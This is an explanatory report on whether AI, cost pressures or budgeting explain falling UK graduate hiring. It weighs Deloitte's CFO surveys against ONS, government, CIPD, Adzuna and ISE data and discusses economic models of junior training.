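Deloitte sells advice on AI and recruits graduates itself. Its US firm's *Finance Workforce Strategy in the AI Era* addresses CFOs and covers how AI is changing the management of finance staff. News that finance chiefs are becoming more positive about AI helps Deloitte sell such services, and a finding that cost control holds back graduate hiring more than AI does is convenient for a company that sells AI projects. Some of the CFOs may also be Deloitte clients.

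None of this is evidence that Deloitte altered the answers. It published the net 47% for AI, even though that figure reflects poorly on the technology. Its interests are more likely to affect which questions it asks and which results it leads with in a press release. The summary, for example, described growing optimism as optimism, which favoured AI but could equally have been careless editing.

The survey also reaches CFOs of major companies, a hard-to-reach group that larger surveys often lack. They know about budget decisions before those decisions show up in job advertisements or official statistics. Deloitte publishes past results for its recurring questions on its website and through financial data services such as Bloomberg, so outsiders can check new results against old ones. If similar companies volunteer each time, some of the bias cancels out in comparisons between quarters.

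Large swings in the regular series can be informative despite the small panel. Confidence fell by 44 points between December and March, to the six-year low reported in Deloitte's *UK finance leaders’ confidence drops as geopolitical risk dominates agenda* (2026). If the two panels were random samples, the margin of error on that change would be at most 32 points. There are no earlier graduate figures to compare with yet.

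## Why a company might buy AI and hire fewer graduates

A company that spends more on AI and takes on fewer graduates may have separate reasons for each. It might be short of money, its software might do work that trainees used to do, or it might be paying for the software out of the recruitment budget. Economic theory makes different predictions in each case.

### Saving money by not recruiting

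A company that cancels a place on next year's graduate scheme saves a salary and the cost of training, and owes nobody redundancy pay. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute, points out in *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026) that freezing recruitment is easier than laying off existing staff. (NEET stands for "not in education, employment or training".) Employment fell much further among people aged 16 to 24 than among older adults after the recession of the early 1990s, the financial crisis and the pandemic, all of which began before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

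Uncertainty gives a company a further reason to wait, because it can't recover the money spent recruiting and training someone it turns out not to need. Suppose business is as likely to pick up as not, and a trainee will bring in £30,000 more than they cost if it does and £20,000 less if it doesn't. Hiring now is worth £5,000 on average. Waiting a year, and hiring only if business has picked up, is worth £15,000 on average, so the company should wait unless the delay costs more than £10,000. If the possible gain were £15,000 and the possible loss £5,000, hiring now would still be worth £5,000, but waiting would add only £2,500. Greater uncertainty can therefore reduce hiring even if the average forecast stays the same.

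The same reasoning applies to a new factory, so uncertainty normally holds back investment as well as recruitment. But a company can often cancel a software subscription at short notice, while a graduate scheme commits it for two or three years. An anxious finance chief might therefore renew the software and hire fewer graduates, even if the software did none of the trainees' work.

### Payroll tax, minimum wages and employment law

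The government has also made new employees more expensive. In April 2025 it raised the rate of employer National Insurance from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the threshold at which employers start paying. The old threshold was £175 a week, or £9,100 a year, according to the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Tax and NIC rates and bands*. For a graduate who starts on £32,000, the yearly bill changed as follows:

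before April 2025: 13.8% × (£32,000 − £9,100) = £3,160

since April 2025: 15% × (£32,000 − £5,000) = £4,050

The 15% rate and the £5,000 threshold still apply in 2026–27, according to the government's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*. The extra £890 raises the combined cost of salary and tax by 2.5%. An employer with a fixed budget for 200 such graduates would have to hire five fewer. The tax increase could therefore explain a slightly smaller intake, but not a cut of a third.

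The increase was a larger share of pay for low-paid jobs. For anyone earning £9,100 or more, it was about £506 plus 1.2% of salary. This was 2.8% of pay for the graduate on £32,000 and 6.8% for a part-time worker on £9,100.

Employers pay no National Insurance on the first £50,270 of an apprentice's salary until the apprentice turns 25. The same relief covers all employees under 21. A company that pays a 22-year-old apprentice £32,000 saves the £4,050 it would owe on a graduate of the same age and salary. This favours apprenticeships over ordinary graduate jobs, though a graduate under 25 in a recognised apprenticeship also qualifies. *NIM01311*, a page of the National Insurance manual published by the tax authority HMRC, gives the example of a 23-year-old apprentice who earns £1,600 in a month and costs the employer no National Insurance.

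Large employers also pay an Apprenticeship Levy of 0.5% of their pay bill, less a £15,000 allowance. They can use this money to train apprentices, which gives them another reason to take some on.

Minimum wages have risen quickly for the youngest workers. The hourly rate for people aged 18 to 20 rose from £8.60 to £10.00 in April 2025 and to £10.85 a year later, increases of 16.3% and 8.5%. The rate for people aged 21 and over is £12.71, or about £24,800 a year for a 37.5-hour week. Someone on £32,000 earns about £16.40 an hour, so these rises don't directly affect the pay of graduates on that salary. They matter more to shops, pubs and hotels, where many graduates work while they look for a better job.

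The Employment Rights Act 2025 makes a bad hire riskier. From January 2027, employees can claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years. Business groups complain that such changes, along with higher taxes and wages, could make companies less willing to risk hiring newcomers, according to The Week's *Why is youth unemployment so high?* Their complaint makes sense in theory, because a graduate with no work record is harder to judge than an experienced applicant, but this doesn't show how large the effect is. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research put the combined effect of the tax, wage and employment law changes at around 7% of the real cost of hiring an entry-level worker, according to the website Spill. That figure is an average over many kinds of job and is probably too high for a graduate on £32,000.

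According to MoneyWeek's *The scourge of youth unemployment in Britain*, Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, told a parliamentary committee that the tax and minimum wage increases had particularly affected people aged 16 to 21. Most of that group are too young to have a degree, and employers pay no National Insurance on most under-21s, so the wage increases are the more likely cause. The IFS found that employment among those aged 21 to 24 had been falling gradually since late 2022. It doubts that the tax rise was the main cause because the trend did not visibly change when the government announced the rise in October 2024 or when it took effect. Its estimates of the minimum wage's effect on youth employment were inconclusive.

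### Software that does trainees' work

New recruits in offices often draft documents, check figures and gather data. If AI does much of this, an experienced employee can produce the same amount with fewer juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, divide the effect on demand for juniors into three parts:

- **Displacement:** AI takes over some of the simpler tasks completely.
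- **Productivity:** juniors do their remaining tasks faster, so each task needs fewer hours.
- **Reallocation:** juniors with AI can handle some work that seniors used to do.

Suppose a department needs 10,000 hours of junior work a year and AI takes over 4,000 of them. If juniors then do the remaining 6,000 hours of work 20% faster, the department needs only 5,000 hours. Moving 1,000 hours of senior work to juniors would bring the total back to 6,000, still 40% below where it started. Of these three changes, only the last increases the need for juniors, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of it in US job advertisements.

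The productivity argument depends on one task limiting how much of another a company can use. If a law firm's partners have no more time to review contracts, the firm can't use twice as many drafts, so it needs fewer people to write them when AI makes drafting faster.

Companies may also cut recruitment before the software is ready. Hosseini and Lichtinger set out a model in which changing the size of the workforce is expensive. In their model, a company that expects AI to do certain jobs soon will avoid hiring people for them now so that it doesn't have to dismiss them later. This makes particular sense for graduate schemes, since someone recruited in the 2026/27 season may not finish training until 2029 or 2030. If companies overestimate what AI will be able to do by then, the fall in hiring may be temporary.

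### How AI could increase graduate hiring

A company that lowers its costs with AI can charge less and sell more. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by 20%. The company must then produce 25% more to keep the same number of people busy (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If wages are half its costs, the saving allows a price cut of only about 10%, which would have to raise sales by 25%. Such a rise is more likely in a growing market for new software than in auditing, where a client needs one set of accounts audited a year, whatever the price.

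In research that Hosseini and Lichtinger review, Babina and colleagues found that US firms investing in AI in the 2010s grew faster in both sales and employment. Hampole and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2023 AI reduced demand for labour in the work it affected, but firms expanded elsewhere and total headcount changed little. Most of this growth came before ChatGPT's release, so the findings mostly concern earlier kinds of AI. Growth elsewhere in a company also doesn't help graduates if the new jobs require experience.

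AI could make graduates more attractive to employers by making them productive sooner. In experiments, it consistently helps less experienced workers most on a given task. A recruit who starts to cover their cost after six months instead of twelve is a better investment.

Over the longer run, though, faster learning can reduce the number of trainees a company needs. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model companies in which juniors learn by working and some of them become seniors each year. Their equation for the supply of seniors implies that, once numbers settle down,

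juniors per senior = s / ((1 − j) × q)

where s and j are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each year, and q is the share of juniors who learn enough to be promoted. If a fifth of each group leaves and an eighth of juniors qualify, there are two juniors for every senior. If AI doubles the speed of learning, so that a quarter qualify, one junior per senior is enough to replace the seniors who leave. How much work each person gets through does not appear in the formula, so AI that only makes people faster leaves the ratio unchanged in the long run.

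### One budget for software and salaries

A company that cut its graduate intake to pay for AI would literally be choosing AI over graduates. Lenders, investors and CFOs limit what a company can spend, even though in textbook theory it can borrow for anything that earns more than it costs. Under a fixed limit, each extra pound for software has to come from somewhere else, and unfilled graduate places are easy to cut. These need not be places for graduates whose work AI can do. For example, a retailer could pay for AI that manages its stock by hiring fewer trainee buyers.

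Some large American technology companies have come close to describing their job cuts this way. LeadDev reports that an internal Meta memo announced the loss of about 10% of roles to improve efficiency and free up money for AI, while Amazon denied that AI was the main reason for its cuts. According to CBS News, Pinterest presented its layoffs as a way to redirect resources to AI. These companies are poor guides to a typical UK employer. Quartz (2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Meta and four other US companies at $660 billion to $690 billion, mostly on data centres and their equipment. Few companies on Deloitte's panel are likely to be building anything similar.

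The evidence is thinner for ordinary companies. *CFOs Slash Hiring to Fund AI* (Noto, 2026) relies on a survey of more than 300 finance executives by the research firm Gartner and an interview with the head of Prophix, which sells finance software. CIO Dive (2026) reports that three-quarters of the CFOs surveyed expected larger technology budgets in 2026, while their expected headcount growth fell from 6% to 2%. They still expected headcount to grow, so "slash" overstates the change, and the two answers don't show that companies slowed hiring to fund technology. Gartner (2026) also reported that CFOs planned similar increases for sales and IT, so any money saved on staff could equally have gone to sales.

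AI can cost enough to compete with salaries. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, cites research that the heaviest business users spend about $7,500 per employee a month. That is $90,000 a year, far more than salary and payroll tax for a UK graduate on £32,000. Uber capped its AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee. By July, ABC News was reporting that other workplaces were also limiting AI costs because productivity had not risen to match. A company in that position may cut both AI spending and graduate hiring, which would look like cost control rather than a choice between them.

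### The training problem

A company that stops recruiting graduates saves money at once but runs short of experienced staff later. The model from Friebel and colleagues shows how the shortage develops. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, a senior can do three and a junior one, and people leave and qualify at the rates in the earlier example. The company employs 200 seniors and 400 juniors. Then AI enables each senior to do four tasks.

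| | Seniors | Juniors | New recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 200 | 400 | 120 |
| First year with AI | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Second year | 180 | 280 | 140 |
| Third year | 172 | 312 | 116 |
| Long run | 167 | 333 | 100 |

In the first year, the company recruits nobody and dismisses 80 juniors, at no cost in the model. It soon has too few seniors and hires more juniors than it did before AI. If the amount of work stays fixed, recruitment eventually settles a sixth below its old level. A sharp fall in graduate hiring could therefore be followed by a partial recovery, but too late for the people who would have started during the freeze, whom Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort".

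A company might hope to avoid the shortage by hiring people its competitors have trained. The economist Gary Becker pointed out decades ago that companies have little reason to pay for skills that are useful anywhere, since a rival can offer the trained employee a higher salary without having paid for the training. If every company relies on the others, too few people are trained. A company can't hire outsiders who already have skills that are useful only there, so an employer with unusual systems or products has more reason to keep its graduate scheme.

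In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains why professional firms used to find it worthwhile to train people who might leave. Trainees did routine work that was worth more than their pay, and the difference covered the cost of teaching them. For example, a law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. If AI does the reviews, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

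In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI alone. They find that training juniors is at least as profitable as it was before AI if the trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as the novice.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where that number comes from. A trainee with no savings pays for lessons by working for less than they produce. They will stay as long as each year's new knowledge raises their future earnings by at least what they give up, which means that their output must grow at the interest rate, r. If it starts at a and ends at b, the employer's profit in today's money is

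profit = (a / r) × ln(b / a)

The firm's profit from training a graduate is highest when the trainee's starting output equals a trained worker's output divided by e (about 2.718). If a trained lawyer produces £120,000 a year, the best starting level is about £44,000, so AI that can do £40,000 worth of work makes no difference. If AI can do £60,000 worth, the firm has to start the trainee at that level, and its profit falls by about 6%. At £100,000, profit falls by nearly 60%, because there is so little left to teach that training takes less than a fifth as long as it would from £44,000.

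AI can also raise the output of fully trained lawyers. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the floor and the ceiling of a trainee's value. If experts gain a lot from AI, training remains worthwhile even when AI does most of the beginner's work.

Automation may do harm that a count of entry-level jobs would miss. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which automation lets the best experts manage with fewer novices, and the displaced novices work for less skilled experts instead. Output rises immediately, but these novices learn less and later teach less, so growth can slow even if the number of novices with jobs stays the same. The effect reverses if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they take on more novices in total.

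The novices in Ide's model would pay to work with a better expert, but they have no money and their wages can't fall below zero. In the UK, the minimum wage limits how much pay a graduate can give up in exchange for training. That minimum is much lower, at £8 an hour, for anyone in the first year of an apprenticeship.

### How to tell the explanations apart

If cost pressure is the main cause, hiring should fall in entry-level jobs of all kinds, from trainee accountants to kitchen staff. If AI is replacing juniors, the fall should be concentrated in occupations with high AI exposure, where current AI could do or speed up much of the work. Experienced staff in those occupations should fare better than beginners. If companies are cutting hiring because AI and salaries come out of the same budget, the cuts should be deepest at companies whose AI bills have grown most, whatever work their graduates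 do.

The IFS made a simple comparison of graduates and non-graduates who had left education within the previous two years. Graduates' risk of being out of work and education had not risen relative to that of non-graduates, although graduate jobs are generally more exposed to AI. This is evidence against AI being the main cause of young people's difficulties. But AI could have reduced jobs for both groups, or minimum wages could have hurt non-graduates while AI hurt graduates. Graduates who can't find professional work may also take jobs that would have gone to school leavers.

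Comparing occupations by AI exposure has a different weakness. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones that people can do from home. Remote work spread rapidly after the pandemic, and if it makes beginners harder to supervise and train, companies could be hiring fewer of them for these jobs because of remote work rather than AI.

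## What other surveys of UK employers found

Deloitte asked finance chiefs about AI and jobs again in autumn 2026, and 52% expected the technology to reduce headcount. A few months earlier, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) had asked UK businesses how AI had affected their headcount so far. Only 6% of those using AI to improve their operations reported a fall. The two figures can both be accurate, because Deloitte asked CFOs of large companies what they expected, while the ONS asked businesses of many sizes what had already happened.

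### What employers expect

Deloitte surveyed 66 CFOs between 17 September and 1 October, including 12 from FTSE 100 companies and 25 from the FTSE 250, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In that group, 52% is 34 people, and a random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

The autumn result is the share of CFOs who expected AI to reduce total headcount. It doesn't show a rise from July's net 47%, which is the share who expected AI to reduce their graduate hiring minus the share who expected an increase. The July share expecting a reduction was between 47% and 73.5%, so more CFOs may have expected AI to reduce graduate hiring than later expected it to reduce total headcount. That would make sense, since a company can take on fewer trainees while it grows.

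A CFO who expects headcount to fall may not plan to dismiss anyone, although Bloomberg described many large businesses as "ready to replace staff" with AI over the next year. A company can shrink by not replacing everyone who leaves. This was the main method that UK firms expecting AI cuts described to Yotzov and colleagues.

Two-thirds (67%) of the CFOs Deloitte surveyed said they had achieved just a quarter of the changes they ultimately expect from AI. Only a third thought it would help to increase profit margins in the next year. If the same CFOs answered the questions on margins and headcount, at least 19% expected AI to cut headcount without helping margins. Some may think AI will cost as much as it saves, or that competitors will force them to pass the savings on to customers. Others may expect to pay for software and redundancies this year and see the benefit later.

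If most of the change is still to come, small effects so far don't rule out large ones later. Suppose a quarter of the change had happened when UK executives reported a 0.14% fall in employment to Yotzov and colleagues. If the rest reduced employment at the same rate, it would fall by another 0.42%, but the same executives expected a 1.4% fall within three years. Either they expect later uses of AI to replace far more work than the early ones did, or they are overestimating. The comparison is rough, because Deloitte's companies are larger and its CFOs answered most of a year later.

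Executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected gain in output per worker would therefore come from producing more and half from employing fewer people.

Personnel managers seem less inclined than finance chiefs to expect cuts. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources, published its autumn 2026 Labour Market Outlook at about the same time as Deloitte's survey. A quarter of the employers who were aware of AI use in their organisation expected it to reduce headcount, about half of Deloitte's share. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because the CIPD's figure leaves out employers who knew of no AI use, few of whom would expect AI to cut jobs. If 60% of employers were aware of AI use, for example, that quarter would be 15% of all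 employers.

None of these forecasts is specific to entry-level workers. In August 2026, the Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University, surveyed 1,001 businesses about entry-level vacancies, which is closer to what Deloitte asked in July. It found that 36% had cut these vacancies, and six in ten of the largest businesses blamed AI and automation.

This result partly supports the July survey, because large employers do give AI as a reason for recruiting fewer beginners. But "automation" also covers self-service tills and warehouse machinery, and "entry-level" includes jobs for school leavers. A supermarket that installs new tills and hires fewer 18-year-olds could give the same answer as a law firm that uses AI to review contracts. Employers that blame AI may also blame wages and taxes, so the result doesn't show that AI mattered more than costs. Bloomberg named both AI and high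 employment costs as reasons British firms were expanding with fewer roles.

The 36% also leaves out any businesses that added entry-level vacancies and, like Deloitte's net balances, doesn't show how many places were lost.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The ONS included its questions in the June 2026 round of its regular survey of business conditions. About 35% of businesses with ten or more employees were using at least one AI technology, up from around 12% in late 2023. Close to 60% of users said they used it to improve their operations, the most common purpose. The effects on headcount in that group were small:

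| Effect of AI on headcount | Share of businesses using AI to improve operations |
|---|---|
| No change | 63% |
| Decrease | 6% |
| Increase | 1% |
| Not sure or not applicable | about 30% |

Of the businesses that gave the ONS a definite answer, nine in ten had seen no change, very close to the 89% of UK executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment. The ONS result is equivalent to a net 5% reporting a decrease.

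The 6% is also a share of a share. A rough figure for all businesses with ten or more employees is

35% × 60% × 6% = 1.3%

so about one in 80 was using AI to improve its operations and had reduced headcount as a result. Some others will have cut jobs after adopting AI for a different purpose, though the ONS found that they were less likely to.

We would expect that difference between purposes if AI was taking over tasks, but cost pressure could also explain it. A company that is short of money is more likely to try AI as a way to find efficiencies, and to employ fewer people whether or not the AI works. The ONS figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

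Most companies were not using AI enough to change how many people they needed. Businesses that used AI had an average of about 1.6 AI technologies each, up from 1.4 in late 2023. Among those with ten or more employees, 10% said they used AI extensively. Only 15% of businesses said that more than half of their staff used AI in their daily work. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, 49% used AI, and 9% of those used it extensively, or about 4% of all businesses that size. The true share could be higher, since large businesses were much more likely to be unsure how much AI they used.

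Senior managers also spent little time using AI. More than two-thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it regularly, but they averaged an hour and a half a week.

The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel produced similar findings. In January 2026 responses cited by the ONS, most firms said AI had made no material difference to their number of employees over the previous three years. This does not independently confirm the UK findings of Yotzov and colleagues, whose British answers came from the same panel. Executives in all four countries answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the paper by NBER, the American economic research organisation that circulated it. The ONS runs a separate survey, so its agreement with the panel is stronger evidence.

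However, three years is a long period to ask about when AI use is spreading this fast. The period began in late 2022 or early 2023, and in late 2023 only about an eighth of businesses with ten or more employees used AI. If nearly all of AI's effect on jobs came in the last few months, the three-year total would still look small. The ONS question is more recent, but it also covers only change up to now and doesn't show whether the pace is increasing.

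The ONS also asked which kinds of jobs AI had affected. Among businesses that used machine learning to process data, 41% reported an effect on administrative or clerical jobs and 39% on data analysis. More than half of those using AI to create images or video reported an effect on creative or design jobs. Graduates often start in these kinds of jobs. But an "effect" can be a change in someone's tasks, and the answers cover experienced staff as well as beginners.

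Other polls have found much more positive results. TechRadar's *Everyone said AI would kill jobs* reports an August 2026 survey in which 54% of UK businesses said AI had created new jobs, whereas only 1% in the ONS group reported higher headcount. A company that appoints one AI manager and closes three clerical posts has created a job but reduced its headcount by two, so it could truthfully say yes in the first survey and report a decrease in the second. The 54% is evidence that companies are hiring people to work with AI, but it is little evidence about the total number of jobs or whether a recent graduate could get one of the new ones.

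### What companies spend on AI

In Deloitte's July survey, 93% of CFOs expected UK businesses in general to invest more in digital technology, which includes much more than AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade asked businesses about their own plans for AI in its *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Interviewers completed 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses between 7 January and 21 April.

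Of the businesses using AI or planning to, 65% expected larger AI budgets, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. That group was a minority of all businesses. The survey found that 32% used AI, twice the share a year earlier, and another 6% planned to. The rest either had no plans to adopt it (24%) or thought it irrelevant to their organisation (38%). The share of all businesses expecting to spend more on AI was therefore

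65% × (32% + 6%) = about 25%

A quarter of businesses is far fewer than the 93% suggests. Deloitte's CFOs may have been thinking of large companies, where AI is more common. The government found that 52% of larger firms used it, and if they were as likely as other users to expect a bigger budget, at least a third of larger firms would be raising their spending. Larger firms also account for much of British businesses' technology spending, so total spending could rise quickly even if most small firms spent nothing.

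The interviews began in January and ended after the war between the United States and Iran had pushed up energy prices. Some businesses therefore described their AI budgets before prices rose and may since have revised them.

A "larger budget" for AI can still be small in manufacturing, retail and hospitality, where the ONS found that businesses most often used free AI software. Businesses in professional and technical services, which include law, accountancy and engineering, were more likely to buy it. These fields also recruit many graduates, so AI spending is more likely to compete with trainees' salaries there than in hospitality.

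Estimates of actual AI spending vary widely in quality. The Independent's *UK firms splash out almost £236,000 in past year on AI* covers a Barclays poll of 1,000 decision-makers. Companies with more than 250 workers had spent an average of £400,000 on AI and "emerging technologies" over 12 months, while medium-sized companies had spent £225,500 and small companies £125,250.

The figure for small companies is hard to believe. The UK has more than a million small employers, and at £125,250 each they would have spent over £125 billion in a year. Nearly nine in ten companies in the poll were turning to AI to solve important business problems, while the official surveys found that about a third of businesses used it at all, so Barclays probably reached an unusually enthusiastic group. The overall average of £236,000 is also misleading. It is close to the simple average of the three size groups,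 about £250,000, which suggests that the poll included similar numbers of small, medium and large companies, even though nearly all UK businesses are small.

The £400,000 figure for large companies is more plausible. A graduate on £32,000 costs about £36,050 a year with employer National Insurance, so £400,000 would pay for 11 graduates for a year. An employer that takes on 200 graduates a year would still hire 189 if it raised the whole sum by cutting its intake. The spending works out at £1,600 per person in a workforce of 250, or £80 in a workforce of 5,000. Few companies spending this much would need to close a graduate scheme to pay for their AI.

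FTSE 100 companies may spend far more than the average firm with over 250 workers, so their two budgets could compete seriously. Future AI bills may also be larger. *Nearly half of UK employers plan big AI spend* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 48% of UK employers were planning large AI spending in a November 2026 survey of 11,200 people by the recruitment company Hays. In the government survey, a quarter of businesses expected larger AI budgets. Employers may have expanded their plans since the spring, but Hays also deals with employers that are recruiting, while the government's sample included many small firms with no interest in AI.

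Most adopters have not yet seen AI lower their costs. In the government survey, 24% said their costs had fallen, 64% saw no immediate financial effect and 9% said costs had risen. Half reported higher productivity, which they described as modest. Productivity can rise without costs falling, because a company whose staff finish their work sooner saves no money until it employs fewer of them or gives them more to sell. If 24% had lower costs while only about 6% of the ONS group had lower headcount, many of the savings must have come from something other than jobs, such as spending less on outside designers.

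How companies used AI helps to explain the modest gains. Most relied on simple tools, particularly for generating text. Of the businesses that used AI or planned to, 81% named administration as an area of use, 71% marketing and 66% IT. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. A company that finds AI merely convenient has little reason to plan next year's graduate intake around it.

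Employers also have to split their budgets between software and the people who use it. In the government survey, a lack of skills or understanding was a barrier for 67% of adopters and 78% of those planning to adopt. Hays found that 35% of UK employers planned to train their staff, so at least 13% planned large AI spending without training. Multiverse, which has a commercial interest because it sells training, made a similar complaint in October.

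A company that lacks AI skills could also recruit graduates who already know how to use AI. Among businesses that told the ONS a lack of expertise had held back their use of AI, around 62% were training or retraining existing staff. They may also have been recruiting, but companies that need AI skills will not automatically hire graduates to get them.

### Why the results differ

The surveys look contradictory mainly because they asked different people about different things.

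| Survey | Date of answers | Who answered | Past or future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | September–October 2026 | 66 CFOs, mostly of large companies | Future | 52% expected AI to cut headcount |
| CIPD | Autumn 2026 | Employers aware of AI use in their organisation | Future | A quarter expected AI to cut headcount |
| Work Foundation | August 2026 | 1,001 businesses | Past | 36% had cut entry-level vacancies, for any reason |
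| ONS | June 2026 | Businesses using AI to improve operations | Past | 6% reported lower headcount because of AI, 1% higher |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | Senior executives, UK results | Past | 89% reported no effect on employment |

Company size accounts for part of the gap. The ONS found that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. Yotzov and colleagues also found that AI use was more common at larger, more productive and higher-paying firms, the kind that run graduate schemes. A survey of mostly small businesses will therefore understate AI's effect on the employers that matter most to graduates. But size can't be the whole explanation, because medium-sized businesses were the most likely to report lower headcount to the ONS, at just under 7%. The ONS results don't suggest that half of large businesses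 had already cut jobs because of AI.

AI use also varies by industry. The ONS found that 58% of businesses in information and communication used AI, compared with 13% in construction. In the government survey, the shares were 61% in information and communication and 39% in finance. An average for the whole economy combines software companies and banks, which recruit many graduates, with builders and cafés, which recruit few.

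Estimates of how many companies use AI depend on the question asked. The ONS found that 35% of companies with ten or more employees use it, while Yotzov and colleagues found that 71% of UK companies do. According to the ONS, lower estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or particular departments, while higher ones come from asking senior executives whether the company uses any AI technology anywhere. Employers may also miss some use by staff, since 55% of employed people told the ONS they used AI for work or education.

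The share of AI users that report cutting jobs depends on how a survey defines use. If three companies in every hundred had cut jobs because of AI, that would be 8.6% of users when 35 of the hundred count as users, but 4.2% when 71 do. The government's figures for AI use, 32% for all businesses and 52% for larger firms, are close to those of the ONS, so the narrower definition at least gives consistent results.

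The respondent's job may also affect the answers. A CFO may promise the board savings from AI before departments decide which posts to leave empty, and the personnel manager who answers the CIPD survey would hear about the cut only later. If so, finance chiefs are giving an earlier warning, and their higher figure doesn't show that they are wrong. But they are also further from the work, and may count on savings that departments can't deliver. In a large business, the person who completes the ONS form may not know how AI has affected other departments, which could explain some of the "not sure" answers.

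The widest gap is between forecasts and outcomes. Half of CFOs expect cuts, while about one business in 16 reports them. Service firms in the New York Fed's surveys also expected more AI layoffs than they later reported. If the forecasts of Deloitte's panel are right, and half of large UK companies reduce headcount because of AI by the autumn of 2027, the share of large businesses reporting a decrease to the ONS should rise far above its June 2026 level.

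Graduates could lose many places without much change in total headcount. Suppose all companies are the same size, 52% of them cut jobs because of AI, the others make no change, and total employment falls by the 1.4% over three years that UK executives expected. Each company that makes cuts then loses about 2.7% of its staff. An employer of 5,000 people would lose 135 jobs in three years, which it could do without dismissing anyone. But if it normally hires 100 graduates a year and makes the whole reduction by shrinking that intake, it will hire only 55 a year.

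An employer could halve its graduate intake and report no change in headcount by filling the other places with experienced people. The ONS figures are therefore good evidence that AI had not caused widespread job losses by June 2026, but weak evidence about graduate recruitment. Counts of vacancies and hires, such as those of the Institute of Student Employers, measure graduate recruitment directly.

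## How far graduate vacancies and hires have fallen

A month after Deloitte published its July survey, the Telegraph reported on its front page that graduates faced the worst jobs market on record. It used figures from Adzuna, which gathers online job adverts. Adzuna counted 8,383 graduate vacancies in July 2026, 45.6% fewer than a year earlier, according to The Global Recruiter's *Graduate Vacancies Hit Low in Adzuna Report* (2026). In September, the latest month available, it counted 7,826, down 43% on the year and its lowest figure since 2016. But in October ISE (2026), the body for large graduate recruiters, reported that graduate jobs had stabilised.

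Adzuna counts job adverts and the ISE counts people its members have hired, so both results can be accurate even though they give very different pictures of the market Deloitte's CFOs were describing.

### Adverts on a website

Adzuna classes an advert as a graduate vacancy if its title, description or other details show that the employer wants a graduate or requires a degree, as Wonkhe's *Are graduates facing the worst jobs market on record?* explains. The monthly figure is the average number of these adverts on the site each day, not the total for the month. It therefore depends on how long employers leave their adverts up:

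adverts on the site = new adverts per day × days each advert stays up

If the site gained 300 adverts a day and each stayed up for 28 days, it would show 8,400 at a time. If employers began taking adverts down after 14 days because they had enough applicants, the count would halve, even though they were offering as many jobs as before.

The count of adverts can also miss a fall in graduate jobs, because one advert may cover many jobs. A bank that cuts its graduate scheme from 200 places to 100 might post one advert each year.

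Adzuna's count of graduate vacancies leaves out many jobs that graduates do. Hospitals and primary schools were the two most common workplaces for people a year after graduation in 2023–24, according to official data that Wonkhe cites. In July 2026 Adzuna carried 16,389 adverts for hospital nursing, nearly twice its count of graduate vacancies, and many more for teaching. These omissions matter for graduates in general but make little difference to a comparison with Deloitte's survey, which covers companies and not public bodies.

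Adzuna's count peaked at more than 55,000 in mid-2017, and its September 2026 figures imply about 13,700 a year earlier. That is a fall of three-quarters, but jobs for graduates can't have disappeared on that scale. *What do graduates do?* (Greaves, 2026) reports an official survey of people 15 months after they finished first degrees in 2023/24, typically around autumn 2025. Of those in work, 70.9% had professional-level jobs, compared with 71.9% in the previous year's survey. Employers have probably changed where they advertise graduate jobs, or how they describe them, since 2017.

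### People hired by large recruiters

In the ISE's annual survey of its members, *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025), 155 employers reported more than 31,000 hires from over 1.8 million applications in the 2024/25 season. Their graduate hiring fell by 8%, the largest drop since 2020, when hiring fell by 12%, according to Tyler's *Graduate jobs and recruitment reality* (2025).

The 2026 report also covers 155 employers, which received more than 1.7 million applications and filled 31,577 jobs and work experience placements in the 2025/26 season, according to the ISE. These steady-looking totals are not evidence that graduate hiring was steady, because they include apprentices and interns as well as graduates, and the 155 employers may not be the same ones as in 2025.

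The stronger evidence is that the ISE described graduate jobs as stable. A year earlier, its members had forecast a 7% fall for the season, and the ISE is unlikely to have called a fall that large stable. Hiring therefore probably held up better than employers expected. Deloitte's CFOs could also be too pessimistic about the 2026/27 season, though one wrong forecast is weak evidence that another will be wrong.

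The forecast 7% fall depended heavily on a few employers. Tyler (2025), in *5 trends you need to know from ISE’s Recruitment Survey 2025*, explains that a small number of large recruiters planned sharp cuts, while the rest expected growth of 1%. If those few accounted for a quarter of all graduate hires, their planned cuts would have averaged about 31%. Much of the overall fall could have disappeared if one or two of them had changed their plans.

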